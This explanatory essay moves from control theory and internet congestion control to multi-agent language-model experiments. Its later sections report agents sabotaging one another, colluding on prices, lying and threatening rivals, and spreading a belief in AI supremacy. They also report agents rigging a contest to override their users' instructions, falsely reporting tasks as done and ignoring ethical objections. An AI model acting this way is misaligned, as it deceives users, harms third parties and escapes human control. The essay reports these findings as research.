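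Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than the title of their paper suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that people normally use "model" for a reconstruction of a system's variables and structure. A card that lists four weather readings and four heater settings is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it contains nothing about walls, windows or heat. A device that copies its input to its output can be one too. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it never has to infer anything. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a heating system that kept the room at exactly 5 degrees all year would have an entropy of zero.

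Wentworth also gives conditions under which a controller must hold a model. Suppose a night operator watches a company's servers and leaves a note for the day operator, who will see no other record of the night. If the day operator only ever decides whether to restart one server, a single word is enough. But if she could face any of a wide range of decisions and learns which one only in the morning, a note that always lets her choose as well as possible must contain everything the night's records imply about the state of the servers. The shortest such note contains only that information, which Wentworth proves is equivalent to the probability of each possible state, given the records.

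This is a model in a meaningful sense, but the proof requires optimal decisions, a penalty for storing information, and tasks varied enough that any difference in the probabilities matters for at least one of them. A controller that has one job and can tolerate some error meets none of these conditions. The model also describes the system's state, so it need not include how the parts interact.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that it and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions that occur with that state in the set. As the agent acts and senses, these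 beliefs change as a consistent reasoner's would.

The interpretation can be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, whereas the beliefs of a detective eliminating suspects follow the evidence. Because the theorem covers both, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must start by building a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that with definitions this permissive, such theorems provide no evidence that controllers need internal models.

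Conant and Ashby's comments on feedback are more useful in practice. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. After a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. If icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cause, and the blood warms without cooling first. Conant and Ashby called control by error "primitive" because it can never remove all variation. But it needs far less knowledge, since one has to recognise only the error, not everything that might cause it.

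### What the designer of a thermostat has to know

An integral controller is a more precise kind of thermostat. Instead of only switching the heating on and off, it adjusts the heater's power in proportion to the error. Every hour it applies

new power = old power + k × (20 − T),

where T is the room temperature and k is a number that the designer chooses. Let k be 0.1, so that the controller adds 0.1 kilowatts for each degree that the room is too cold, and suppose that each kilowatt warms the room by b = 5 degrees within the hour.

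On a 5-degree day, the unheated room is 15 degrees too cold, so the controller switches on 1.5 kilowatts of heating. The error falls to 7.5 degrees after an hour, then to 3.75, and to less than half a degree after five hours. If someone then opens a window and the room cools by 3 degrees, the new error also halves every hour, although nothing in the controller represents a window. If the house is worse insulated, so that a kilowatt warms it by only 3 degrees, the error shrinks by 30% an hour instead of 50%. The room still ends up at 20 degrees, because the power stops changing only when the error is zero.

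The designer does need to know whether the device heats or cools the house, and roughly how strongly. Each hour the error is multiplied by 1 − kb, so it shrinks only if kb is between 0 and 2. If an electrician has connected the controller to a cooler by mistake, b is negative and the error grows by half every hour. If the heater is five times as strong as the designer thought, the factor is −1.5, and a room that is 2 degrees too cold becomes 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold. If the heater were only three times as strong, the error would still shrink.

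The designer also has to know how old the temperature readings are. If the controller uses readings d hours old, kb has to stay below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

| Age of the reading | Upper limit for kb | Upper limit for k in this house |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 hour | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 hours | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 3 hours | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 6 hours | 0.24 | 0.05 |

With k = 0.1, the controller tolerates readings that are two hours old. With three-hour-old readings, the temperature swings more and more widely.

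Even when all of this is right, the controller cannot fully cancel some disturbances. If the outside temperature falls by one degree every hour, the room stays 2 degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. Under the assumptions of the internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976), a controller can cancel a disturbance completely only if it contains something that generates the same pattern. The integral controller can hold any constant power, so it cancels any constant disturbance, but to cancel a steady fall it needs a second stage that keeps raising the power at a constant rate. In this limited sense, the controller contains a model of the weather's pattern, though not of the house.

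Interactions matter when a building has many such controllers. Suppose each kilowatt still warms its own room by 5 degrees and warms every other room by 1 degree. When all the rooms are cold, all the controllers add power at once. In a building with n rooms, each additional kilowatt per room then warms every room by 5 + (n − 1) degrees. With k = 0.1, the product of k and this warming reaches the limit of 2 at 16 rooms. From 17 rooms on, the whole building alternates between too hot and too cold, although each controller works well when the others are off. To prevent this, the designer also needs to know the combined effect of the other heaters on a room, but need not know which heater caused which change.

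### How the internet recovered from congestion

Computers that send data over the internet also adjust to a shared resource, but nobody can count them. A sender divides its data into packets, and the receiver confirms each one with a short message called an acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender transmits the packet again.

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) explained this drop, the first of several "congestion collapses", and presented a remedy.

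In this loop, heavy traffic lengthens the queues at the network's relay computers, so acknowledgements take longer to arrive. Senders that do not wait long enough treat their packets as lost and send copies. The copies lengthen the queues further, and more senders time out. Jacobson and Karels (1988) calculated that the waiting times suggested in the official specification could cope with loads of up to 30% of capacity. At 75%, a packet's round-trip time could vary by a factor of 16.

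Their remedy starts from a principle that they called conservation of packets: a sender that has reached a steady rate should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. An acknowledgement is evidence that a packet has left, so a sender can follow the principle without knowing anything about the route. They also improved the estimate of how long to wait. The number of packets that a sender allows in transit at once, its window, then follows these rules:

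- A new connection starts with one packet and adds one for each acknowledgement, which doubles the window with every round trip.
- When an acknowledgement fails to arrive in time, the sender takes half its current window as the new limit.
- When acknowledgements arrive normally, the window grows by about one packet per round trip.

The last two rules rely on damage in transit being rare. It destroys far fewer than 1% of packets on most routes, so a missing packet almost always means that a queue somewhere was full. The halving is needed because traffic left over from one moment in an overloaded network adds to the load of the next. Queues therefore grow exponentially, and the senders have to slow down at least as fast. The increase has to be gradual because a network fills up easily but takes a long time to clear.

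These rules can also bring senders closer to equal shares without contact between them. Suppose one sender has a window of 15 packets and another has 3, on a route that can hold 20. Both add a packet per round trip until they reach 17 and 5, which together exceed the route's capacity. If both lose a packet, they halve their windows to 8.5 and 2.5. This reduces the difference from 12 to 6, and the next two losses reduce it to 3 and then 1.5. In practice, not all senders lose packets at the same time or have equally long routes. Jacobson and Karels warned that senders alone could not guarantee fair sharing, because only the relay computers where traffic meets have enough information to do so.

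Jacobson and Karels tested the rules with four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry about 25 kilobytes of data per second.

| | Without congestion avoidance | With congestion avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Of these, repeats | 4,000 | 89 |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |

In the first test, about a quarter of the link's capacity went to packets that the receivers already had. In the second, the remaining difference in speed came from older software on two of the receiving computers.

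Jacobson and Karels designed their rules for a network of unknown layout with an "unknown, unknowable and constantly changing population of competing conversations". They did not try to predict how these conversations would affect one another. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* reports that many people credit Jacobson with enabling the internet to expand. This case is probably the best evidence against a strong reading of step 4.

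They did need to understand the loop, though, and they found it by tracing individual packets. Someone who knew only that the network was slow might have made senders repeat their packets sooner, which would have made the collapse worse. The rules also work less well when the conditions they were designed for change. On a wireless link, interference can destroy many packets, and a sender that treats these losses as a sign of congestion slows down unnecessarily. A sender that ignores the rules can also take capacity from those that follow them. Jacobson and Karels hoped relay computers could deal with such senders by discarding most of their packets.

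### Rewards that calm an unstable group

Congestion control gives every sender the same carefully chosen rule. In Hogg and Huberman's remedy for the oscillations among agents that choose between two servers, agents can use different strategies and copy the ones that earn the most, so no one has to know the right rule in advance.

Youssefmir and Huberman describe agents that reconsider their strategies from time to time. The probability that an agent then picks a particular strategy equals that strategy's share of the group's total payoff. If 90% of the agents earn 4 each with one strategy and 10% earn 6 each with another, the second strategy contributes 0.6 to the group's average payoff of 4.2. An agent that reconsiders therefore picks it with a probability of 14%, which is higher than the 10% of agents already using it, so its use spreads.

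In their example, 100 strategies differ only in the age of the information they use. The delays range from 5 to 45 time units, and 99% of the agents start with a delay of 5. The share of agents on server A fluctuates chaotically at first and then settles. This is surprising because every strategy that spreads uses older information than the one most agents started with. The mixture helps because agents with different delays respond to different moments in the past, so their reactions partly cancel.

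In simulations with 5,000 agents, bursts of oscillation repeatedly interrupted the calm. Once the group is calm, all strategies earn about the same, so the rewards no longer favour a stabilising mixture of strategies. The mixture then drifts at random until it can no longer keep the group stable. During the burst that follows, the strategies earn different amounts again, and the rewards restore a stabilising mixture. In another simulation, bursts were more frequent but shorter when agents reconsidered their strategies more often. An operator who checked the group only during a calm period would not know how close it was to the next burst.

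The designer of such a system has to measure payoffs correctly and offer a range of strategies that includes a stabilising mixture. The timing of the rewards matters too. In a chapter of Nadel and Stein's *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems* (1993), Huberman and Hogg point out that their theory assumes rewards for current performance, and that rewarding average past performance could have very different effects.

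The same chapter describes Spawn, an experimental system in which programs used money to bid for time on networked computers. Prices reflect how scarce each computer is, so a program can adapt to them without information about what the others are doing. In a test with nine computers of two types, the ratio of their prices came close to the ratio of their speeds. However, Huberman and Hogg warn that programs that try to predict future demand can destabilise such a market.

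### Systems in which few interactions matter

A designer can also make most interactions too weak to matter. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity*, the source of the idea of near-decomposability, illustrates this with a building. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures vary throughout the building, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms take days to disappear.

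Simon concluded that each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and that over a long period it depends on them only through an aggregate such as their average temperature, not on what happens in individual cubicles.

Suppose that, in the building with an integral controller in every room, insulation reduces the effect of a kilowatt in one room on each of the others from 1 degree to 0.1. An additional kilowatt in every room then warms each room by 5 + 0.1 × (n − 1) degrees, and the limit rises from 16 rooms to 151. The owner does not have to change any controller or find out how the rooms affected one another before the building was insulated.

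But the calculation covers only the walls. If all the rooms get their hot water from one boiler too small for a cold morning, each heater that switches on leaves less hot water for the others, and insulation does not change that. A designer who wants to remove interactions must first find the channels through which they occur. Separation can also remove useful interactions. A company that forbids its purchasing agent from contacting its warehouse agent prevents them from misleading each other, but the company may then order parts it already has.

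### Does a network's wiring show where to steer it?

Many systems have so many connections that nobody can redesign them. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási proposed a way to determine from the wiring alone where one has to intervene. They call a network controllable if suitable signals can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. They use the term "driver nodes" for the parts that need their own signal.

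Their method finds the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same part or end at the same part. The number of driver nodes is the number of parts minus the number of links in this set, or one if the difference is zero. In a chain where A affects B, B affects C, and C affects D, the set includes all three links, so one driver node is enough. If A affects B, C and D directly, all three links start at A, so the set can include only one and the network needs three driver nodes. One driver node is not enough because a signal through A moves B, C and D in fixed proportions, so it cannot raise one of them while lowering another.

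Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied this to dozens of real networks. Controlling networks of genes that regulate one another required signals to about 80% of their parts, while some social networks required signals to very few. The parts that had to receive signals, called driver nodes, tended not to be those with the most connections. If these results held generally, an operator could use a map of the connections to decide where to intervene, without knowing what passes along them.

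Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (2012) that the calculation leaves out how each part behaves by itself. Most real parts gradually return to normal after a disturbance. Suppose a signal's effect fades within minutes in B, hours in C and days in D. An operator can then control all three through A by timing the signals, because by the end an early signal still affects only D, while a late one affects all three. The number of driver nodes falls from three to one, although the wiring is the same. Cowan and colleagues showed that when parts recover in this way, a single signal is enough to control almost any network if the operator can feed it into several parts at once.

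Full controllability can also be more than is needed. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert replied in 2011 that biologists can turn ordinary cells into stem cells by activating only a handful of genes. The 80% figure refers to reaching every possible state of the network, while a biologist wants to reach one state where the cell then stays without further intervention. A network can also be controllable in theory but not in practice. If the effects of signals on C and D fade at almost the same rate, moving C and D in different directions through A takes very large signals.

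In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (2016), Alexander Gates and Luis Rocha tested methods that choose control points from a network's wiring alone, using simple models in which each part is either on or off. The methods sometimes identified too few control points and sometimes too many. A wiring diagram helps an operator contain a failure by showing which parts cannot affect one another, but to choose an intervention, the operator also has to know how the parts respond.

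### Prediction, a few facts, or fewer interactions

How much an operator has to know depends on what she wants to do, even within one system. In the town where 300 booking assistants compete for 600 tables, a cook who orders fish on Thursday has to predict how many guests will come on Friday. If the assistants watch one another and rebook, she may have to simulate all of them, because a count on Friday evening comes too late for her order.

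The restaurants' association has an easier task if it only wants to stop the hoarding. It can charge a fee for each table a party holds, and raise it every day until the parties hold about as many tables as they need. This works like the heating controller. The association has to know roughly how many fewer tables the assistants hold when the fee rises and how long they take to react, but not how they decide.

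The association could also set up a town-wide register that limits each party to one table at a time. All 300 parties would then get a table, and 300 tables would remain free, whatever strategies the assistants used. The association would have to stop assistants from booking under a second name, but it would not need to know how they respond to fees or to one another.

Step 4 is therefore true of the cook, but true of the association only in a much weaker sense. Unlike prediction and the register, the association's fee has to be wrong for several days before it is right. That delay is acceptable for dinner reservations, but not for a power grid that can collapse in 27 seconds. The fee, like a deposit, could also stop working if the assistants learned a way around it.

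## What happens when language-model agents are put together in experiments?

Nobody can write down the rule that a language-model agent follows, as one can for a heating controller or a pricing program, so researchers put several agents in a shared setting and record what they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a wide range of these trials with the company's Claude models, including Sonnet, Opus and the more capable Mythos.

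When a group of agents fails, contact among them may not be the cause, since each agent might have behaved the same way alone. Researchers can test this with an isolated baseline, in which the same agents do the same work without contact. Many researchers instead compare the group with one agent that does the whole job, but then a difference could come from dividing the job as well as from contact.

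### Does contact hurt, or does dividing the work?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made both comparisons. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six collections of tasks, including financial analysis and planning in the video game Minecraft. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. All arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than a single agent did.

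In one kind of team, the agents never exchanged messages, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, all the agents debated one another. In a third, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked the results. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct contact between agents. The table shows the share of tasks that the first three kinds solved in five of the collections.

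| Tasks | One agent | Team without contact | Team that debates | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Minecraft planning | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

When planning in Minecraft, a debating team did worse than a single agent, and a team whose agents had no contact did worse still. The damage therefore came from dividing the work, and discussion repaired some of it. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. Financial analysis divides more naturally into company filings, news and operations, and most of the improvement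 there appeared without any contact between agents.

Contact between agents may have lowered the success rate in the sixth collection, which consists of command-line tasks. A single agent solved 34% of them, a team without contact 35%, and a team with a coordinator 28%. These estimates are rough because each model attempted only 20 of the tasks in each arrangement.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without contact and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. On average, single agents failed at 53% of the tasks, teams with a coordinator at 54%, and teams without contact at 63%, or about 1.2 times as often as single agents. In teams without contact, errors cannot have spread between members,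 because the members exchanged no messages. The errors ended up in the final answer because nobody checked them.

Contact between agents looks more useful in Anthropic's search for security flaws. A swarm of 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source software projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview as the model, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

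Much of this advantage disappears on a fairer comparison. Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Each method found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 flaws were found by both. The swarm's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But because they could also choose where to search and the separate agents could not, the trial does not show how much they gained from talking to one another.

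Unlike agents hunting for bugs, agents building one product have to take account of each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell steeply as the group grew. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet and 980 with Opus but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The model stayed the same while the group grew, which is good evidence that interaction caused the decline.

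The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly by staying out of one another's files. This in effect made the project what Simon calls "nearly decomposable". Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared a good deal of code and still completed most of their changes. The games were bad whichever model built them.

### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same moment. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work on the code) and give it any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile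 itself.

These are cases of correlated behaviour, one of the failure modes Reid and colleagues listed. The agents that chose the branch name probably did not copy it from one another, since they had all just started, and each would presumably have picked it alone. A baseline of isolated agents would therefore show the same coincidence, but not the collision that occurs when 18 agents use the same name in a shared project.

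Correlated behaviour can make a rare mistake much more dangerous without making it more frequent. Suppose 30 agents each mishandle one kind of request in a hundred, and all receive the same request. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that ten or more of them mishandle it is about one in four trillion. If they are copies with identical weaknesses, there is a one in a hundred chance that all 30 mishandle it. In both cases, the average number of mistakes is 0.3, and a test of one agent on many different requests would show a 1% error rate.

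A tester can detect this tendency without assembling a group, by giving one model the same request 30 times and counting how often it makes the same choice. To know how much harm it could do, the tester also has to know what the agents will share.

In another trial, the agents had to get their jobs through the queue of a shared system with limited capacity. Without any other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. An agent alone on the system could have used this tactic harmlessly, but with many agents the result resembles the internet's congestion collapses of the 1980s, when senders that could not get their data through sent more copies. A run with a single agent would show how much of the traffic came from habit and how much from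 the agents' reactions to a crowded queue.

Talking did not always make the agents' choices less alike. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

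Will Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that an agent that misbehaves only in a particular situation can be dangerous if its copies fail together. One feature of a shared environment could set off all of them at once. Safety researchers have worried most about agents that pursue a harmful goal in every situation. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly than the agents in these experiments did, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

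### Conventions and prices that nobody set

Copies of one model can also agree on something that none of them preferred at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random from a group of 24 and had each agent pick one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by the 15th round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

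A convention requires more than one agent, so the agreement came from interaction. But the choice of letter sometimes came from a preference the agents already had. When all 26 letters were available, the groups always settled on A, which agents with empty memories already preferred by a wide margin.

Interaction can turn a slight preference in individual agents into a strong one in the group. Suppose each agent initially picks M over Q 55% of the time, and the group adopts whichever letter more of its members picked. Groups of 24 then adopt M about 69% of the time, and groups of 200 about 92% of the time.

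More surprisingly, some groups favoured certain letters although their members showed no measurable preference in their first round. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to earlier rounds. In one case they examined, an agent that had picked M and then Q, while its partner picked the other letter both times, next picked M 85% of the time. If the letters made no difference, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would pick Q 85% of the time. It picked Q only 45% of the time.

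The bias was therefore present in each agent, but it appeared only after experiences that the agent could not have had alone. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss it. A tester could find it without running a group by writing such histories into one agent's memory, but would need to know which histories to try. This is the difficulty that Bedau described for parts whose behaviour depends on their neighbours, and it supports step 2 of the argument about control, at least for people who know agents only from simple tests.

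Once a group had agreed on a letter, the convention lasted unless enough agents kept using the other letter regardless of the outcome. It took a larger minority of such agents to overturn a letter that groups tended to favour. Anyone trying to change the convention would therefore have to know about this bias, which does not show in the agents' first choices.

Prices can converge in a similar way. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the wholesale price is $10 and every other seller charges $15, a seller who charges $14.99 gets all the customers, so competition pushes the price down towards $10.

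When the agents had a private channel, they talked in the first round about avoiding a price war, and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every means of sending messages, the agents used a public list of offers, which was not meant for negotiation, to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic calls this collusion. Matching prices alone do not prove it, because sellers in full competition would also all charge the same price. Prices that stayed well above $10 would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic gives no figure for the prices the agents reached without messages. A run in which the agents could not see the list would also help, since copies of one model might choose the same price anyway.

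In Vending Bench Arena, another simulated market, agents run competing businesses. Will Anderson reports that Claude models there lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Although a cartel needs several sellers, Anthropic could prevent cartels by changing how it trained each seller.

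### Facts and objections that do not reach the group

A group can also fail because something that one member knows never affects the group's decision. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ana, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. If all points count equally, each agent alone would favour Ana, but together they know four points for Ben and only three for Ana. The group should therefore choose Ben, but it will only do so if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

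Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions with each model, using groups of four agents. The topics included hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

With two options, tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. Most of the models did worse because the facts all the agents shared pointed to the wrong answer. Comparing the group with the single agent does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the single agent had more information than any member of the group. Four agents who each voted on what they knew, without discussion, would probably have been wrong almost every time. Compared with that, discussion helped, though not nearly enough for most models.

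The members of these groups trusted one another's private knowledge too little, but an agent can also trust others too much. In a separate test, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned about the lying, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions if it read carefully. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Because the scouts were scripts, the test measures only the disposition of the agent reading their reports.

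Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting would solve one of these problems and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so an agent can improve on both by better judging which reports to believe.

Ethical objections can get lost in the same way as facts. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles. Ten of the tasks called for a business proposal and resembled cases in which US authorities had taken action against companies. In one, the agents had to propose how a regional bank could grow, which a real lender had done by discriminating against borrowers. The other two tasks called for software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other had to decide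 which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For the software, it depended on the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. The table shows how much higher or lower the organisations scored than single agents built on the same model.

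| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Part of the ethics gap for Opus 4.1 arose because single agents more often refused to write a proposal, which earned them a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals shrank the gap by only 22%. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing their source also rated those from organisations lower, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72.

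Shen and colleagues read the records and found that agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow one, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not. Other agents ignored the emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In one of the software runs, an agent proposed a method that recommended as much false news as possible. The agent reviewing the proposal had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the proposal without comment.

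When an organisation of agents works around those that object, it loses the safeguard that a single agent's refusal would provide. Suppose each of five agents refuses a task 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the organisation delivers a proposal as long as at least one agent is willing. The organisation then fails to deliver only 0.2% of the time. The effect would be weaker if refusals were correlated, since copies that all refuse the same task leave no agent to do it.

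The single agent in this study saw the whole problem, while most members of an organisation saw only a part. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of contact between agents from that of dividing the work, although the ignored emails suggest that contact played a part. On the proposals, the ethics scores of single agents built on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 differed by only 0.07, which could be due to chance, while organisations built on Opus 4.5 scored about 0.5 higher than those built on Opus 4.1. Testing only single agents would therefore have shown hardly any difference between the two models.

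Organisations built on Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but those built on OpenAI's GPT models did not show it consistently. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in organisations. GPT-5-mini did better business alone than in organisations, because its agents often failed to send emails in the required format.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In all of Shen's organisations, the agents worked towards a common goal. Anthropic also studied agents with incompatible instructions. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and started each copy without telling it about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

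Agents built on every model soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. The episodes then ended in one of four ways:

- by truce, when all three agents agreed on how to settle the matter
- by force, when one agent shut the others out
- by passivity, when all but one agent gave up
- without any settlement

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or did not end, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents apologised to one another in notes, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

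The conflict required interaction, since an agent rewriting the program alone would have had nobody to fight. How it ended depended heavily on the model. With the same three tasks and machines, changing only the agents' dispositions and abilities shifted the usual result from lasting conflict to truce. Greater ability alone was not enough to prevent conflict. Agents built on the Mythos models often shut the others out before settling the matter peacefully, and Anthropic warns that more capable agents can also resort to force more quickly.

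Agents can also reach a truce without their users being in control. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language the program ran best in. The Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After it won, the other two accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. No arrangement could have satisfied all three users, but a corrigible agent would have waited for a human to choose instead of settling the question with the other agents.

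### How far do harmful ideas spread?

An agent may also abandon its task because another agent persuades it to. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to spread them once it has adopted them. They used an automated search to find persuasive versions of harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, and of harmful ones, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans.

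In one experiment, a carrier of such an idea joined five other agents working on a software project. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the idea in the notes it kept for itself. The harmless ideas spread among agents built on most of the models. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the carrier could write to only one colleague, who would then have to pass the idea on, the other agents rarely adopted it.

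A second experiment tested whether an idea could spread through a large network of agents that meet briefly and then forget everything except what is in their files. If each carrier of the idea meets n agents and converts each one with probability p, it produces np new carriers on average, and the idea spreads as long as np is greater than 1. For ideas that lead agents to perform a particular action, carriers that had copied the idea into their standing instructions converted 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings per carrier would be enough for the idea to spread. Carriers that had stored it in another file converted 17% and would need six meetings.

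A tester can use a single pair of agents to measure the conversion rate, which describes how one agent responds to another, but not the number of meetings, which depends on the network. An idea with a low conversion rate in a pair test can still spread widely if agents meet often.

Even so, Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, for several reasons. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them, and some warned agents talked others out of ideas they were spreading. Agents with a task to do were less likely to pass an idea on than idle ones. Many ideas also changed as they spread. One began as support for American dominance and, several meetings later, had become concern for the stability of Linux computers.

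When the researchers made the agents communicate through posts on a simulated social network, the same search found no idea that spread well by persuasion alone. They also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas, none of them very successful. Will Anderson suggests that these results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread naturally. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, for instance, some of the agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue.

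*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also describes unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some interactions were friendly and others were attacks. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. All three failures could also occur in an agent that never interacts with another. Case studies also cannot show how often a failure occurs, or how much contact with other agents adds to the risk.

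### What a few hours with copies of one model leave out

Most of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, which exaggerates some problems and hides others. A mixed group would probably show less correlated behaviour. It could also stop some ideas from spreading, since agents built on Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on ideas that spread easily among agents built on Haiku 4.5. But copies of one model share the same habits, so they cannot show the effects of conflicting habits. In the ambulance experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the pairs failed because the two models had learned different conventions.

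Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator solved 12.6 percentage points fewer tasks than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated solved 2 points more. Kim and colleagues attribute most of that small gain to the stronger model, not to the mixture. Thirteen teams on one kind of task are too few to establish how mixed teams behave in general.

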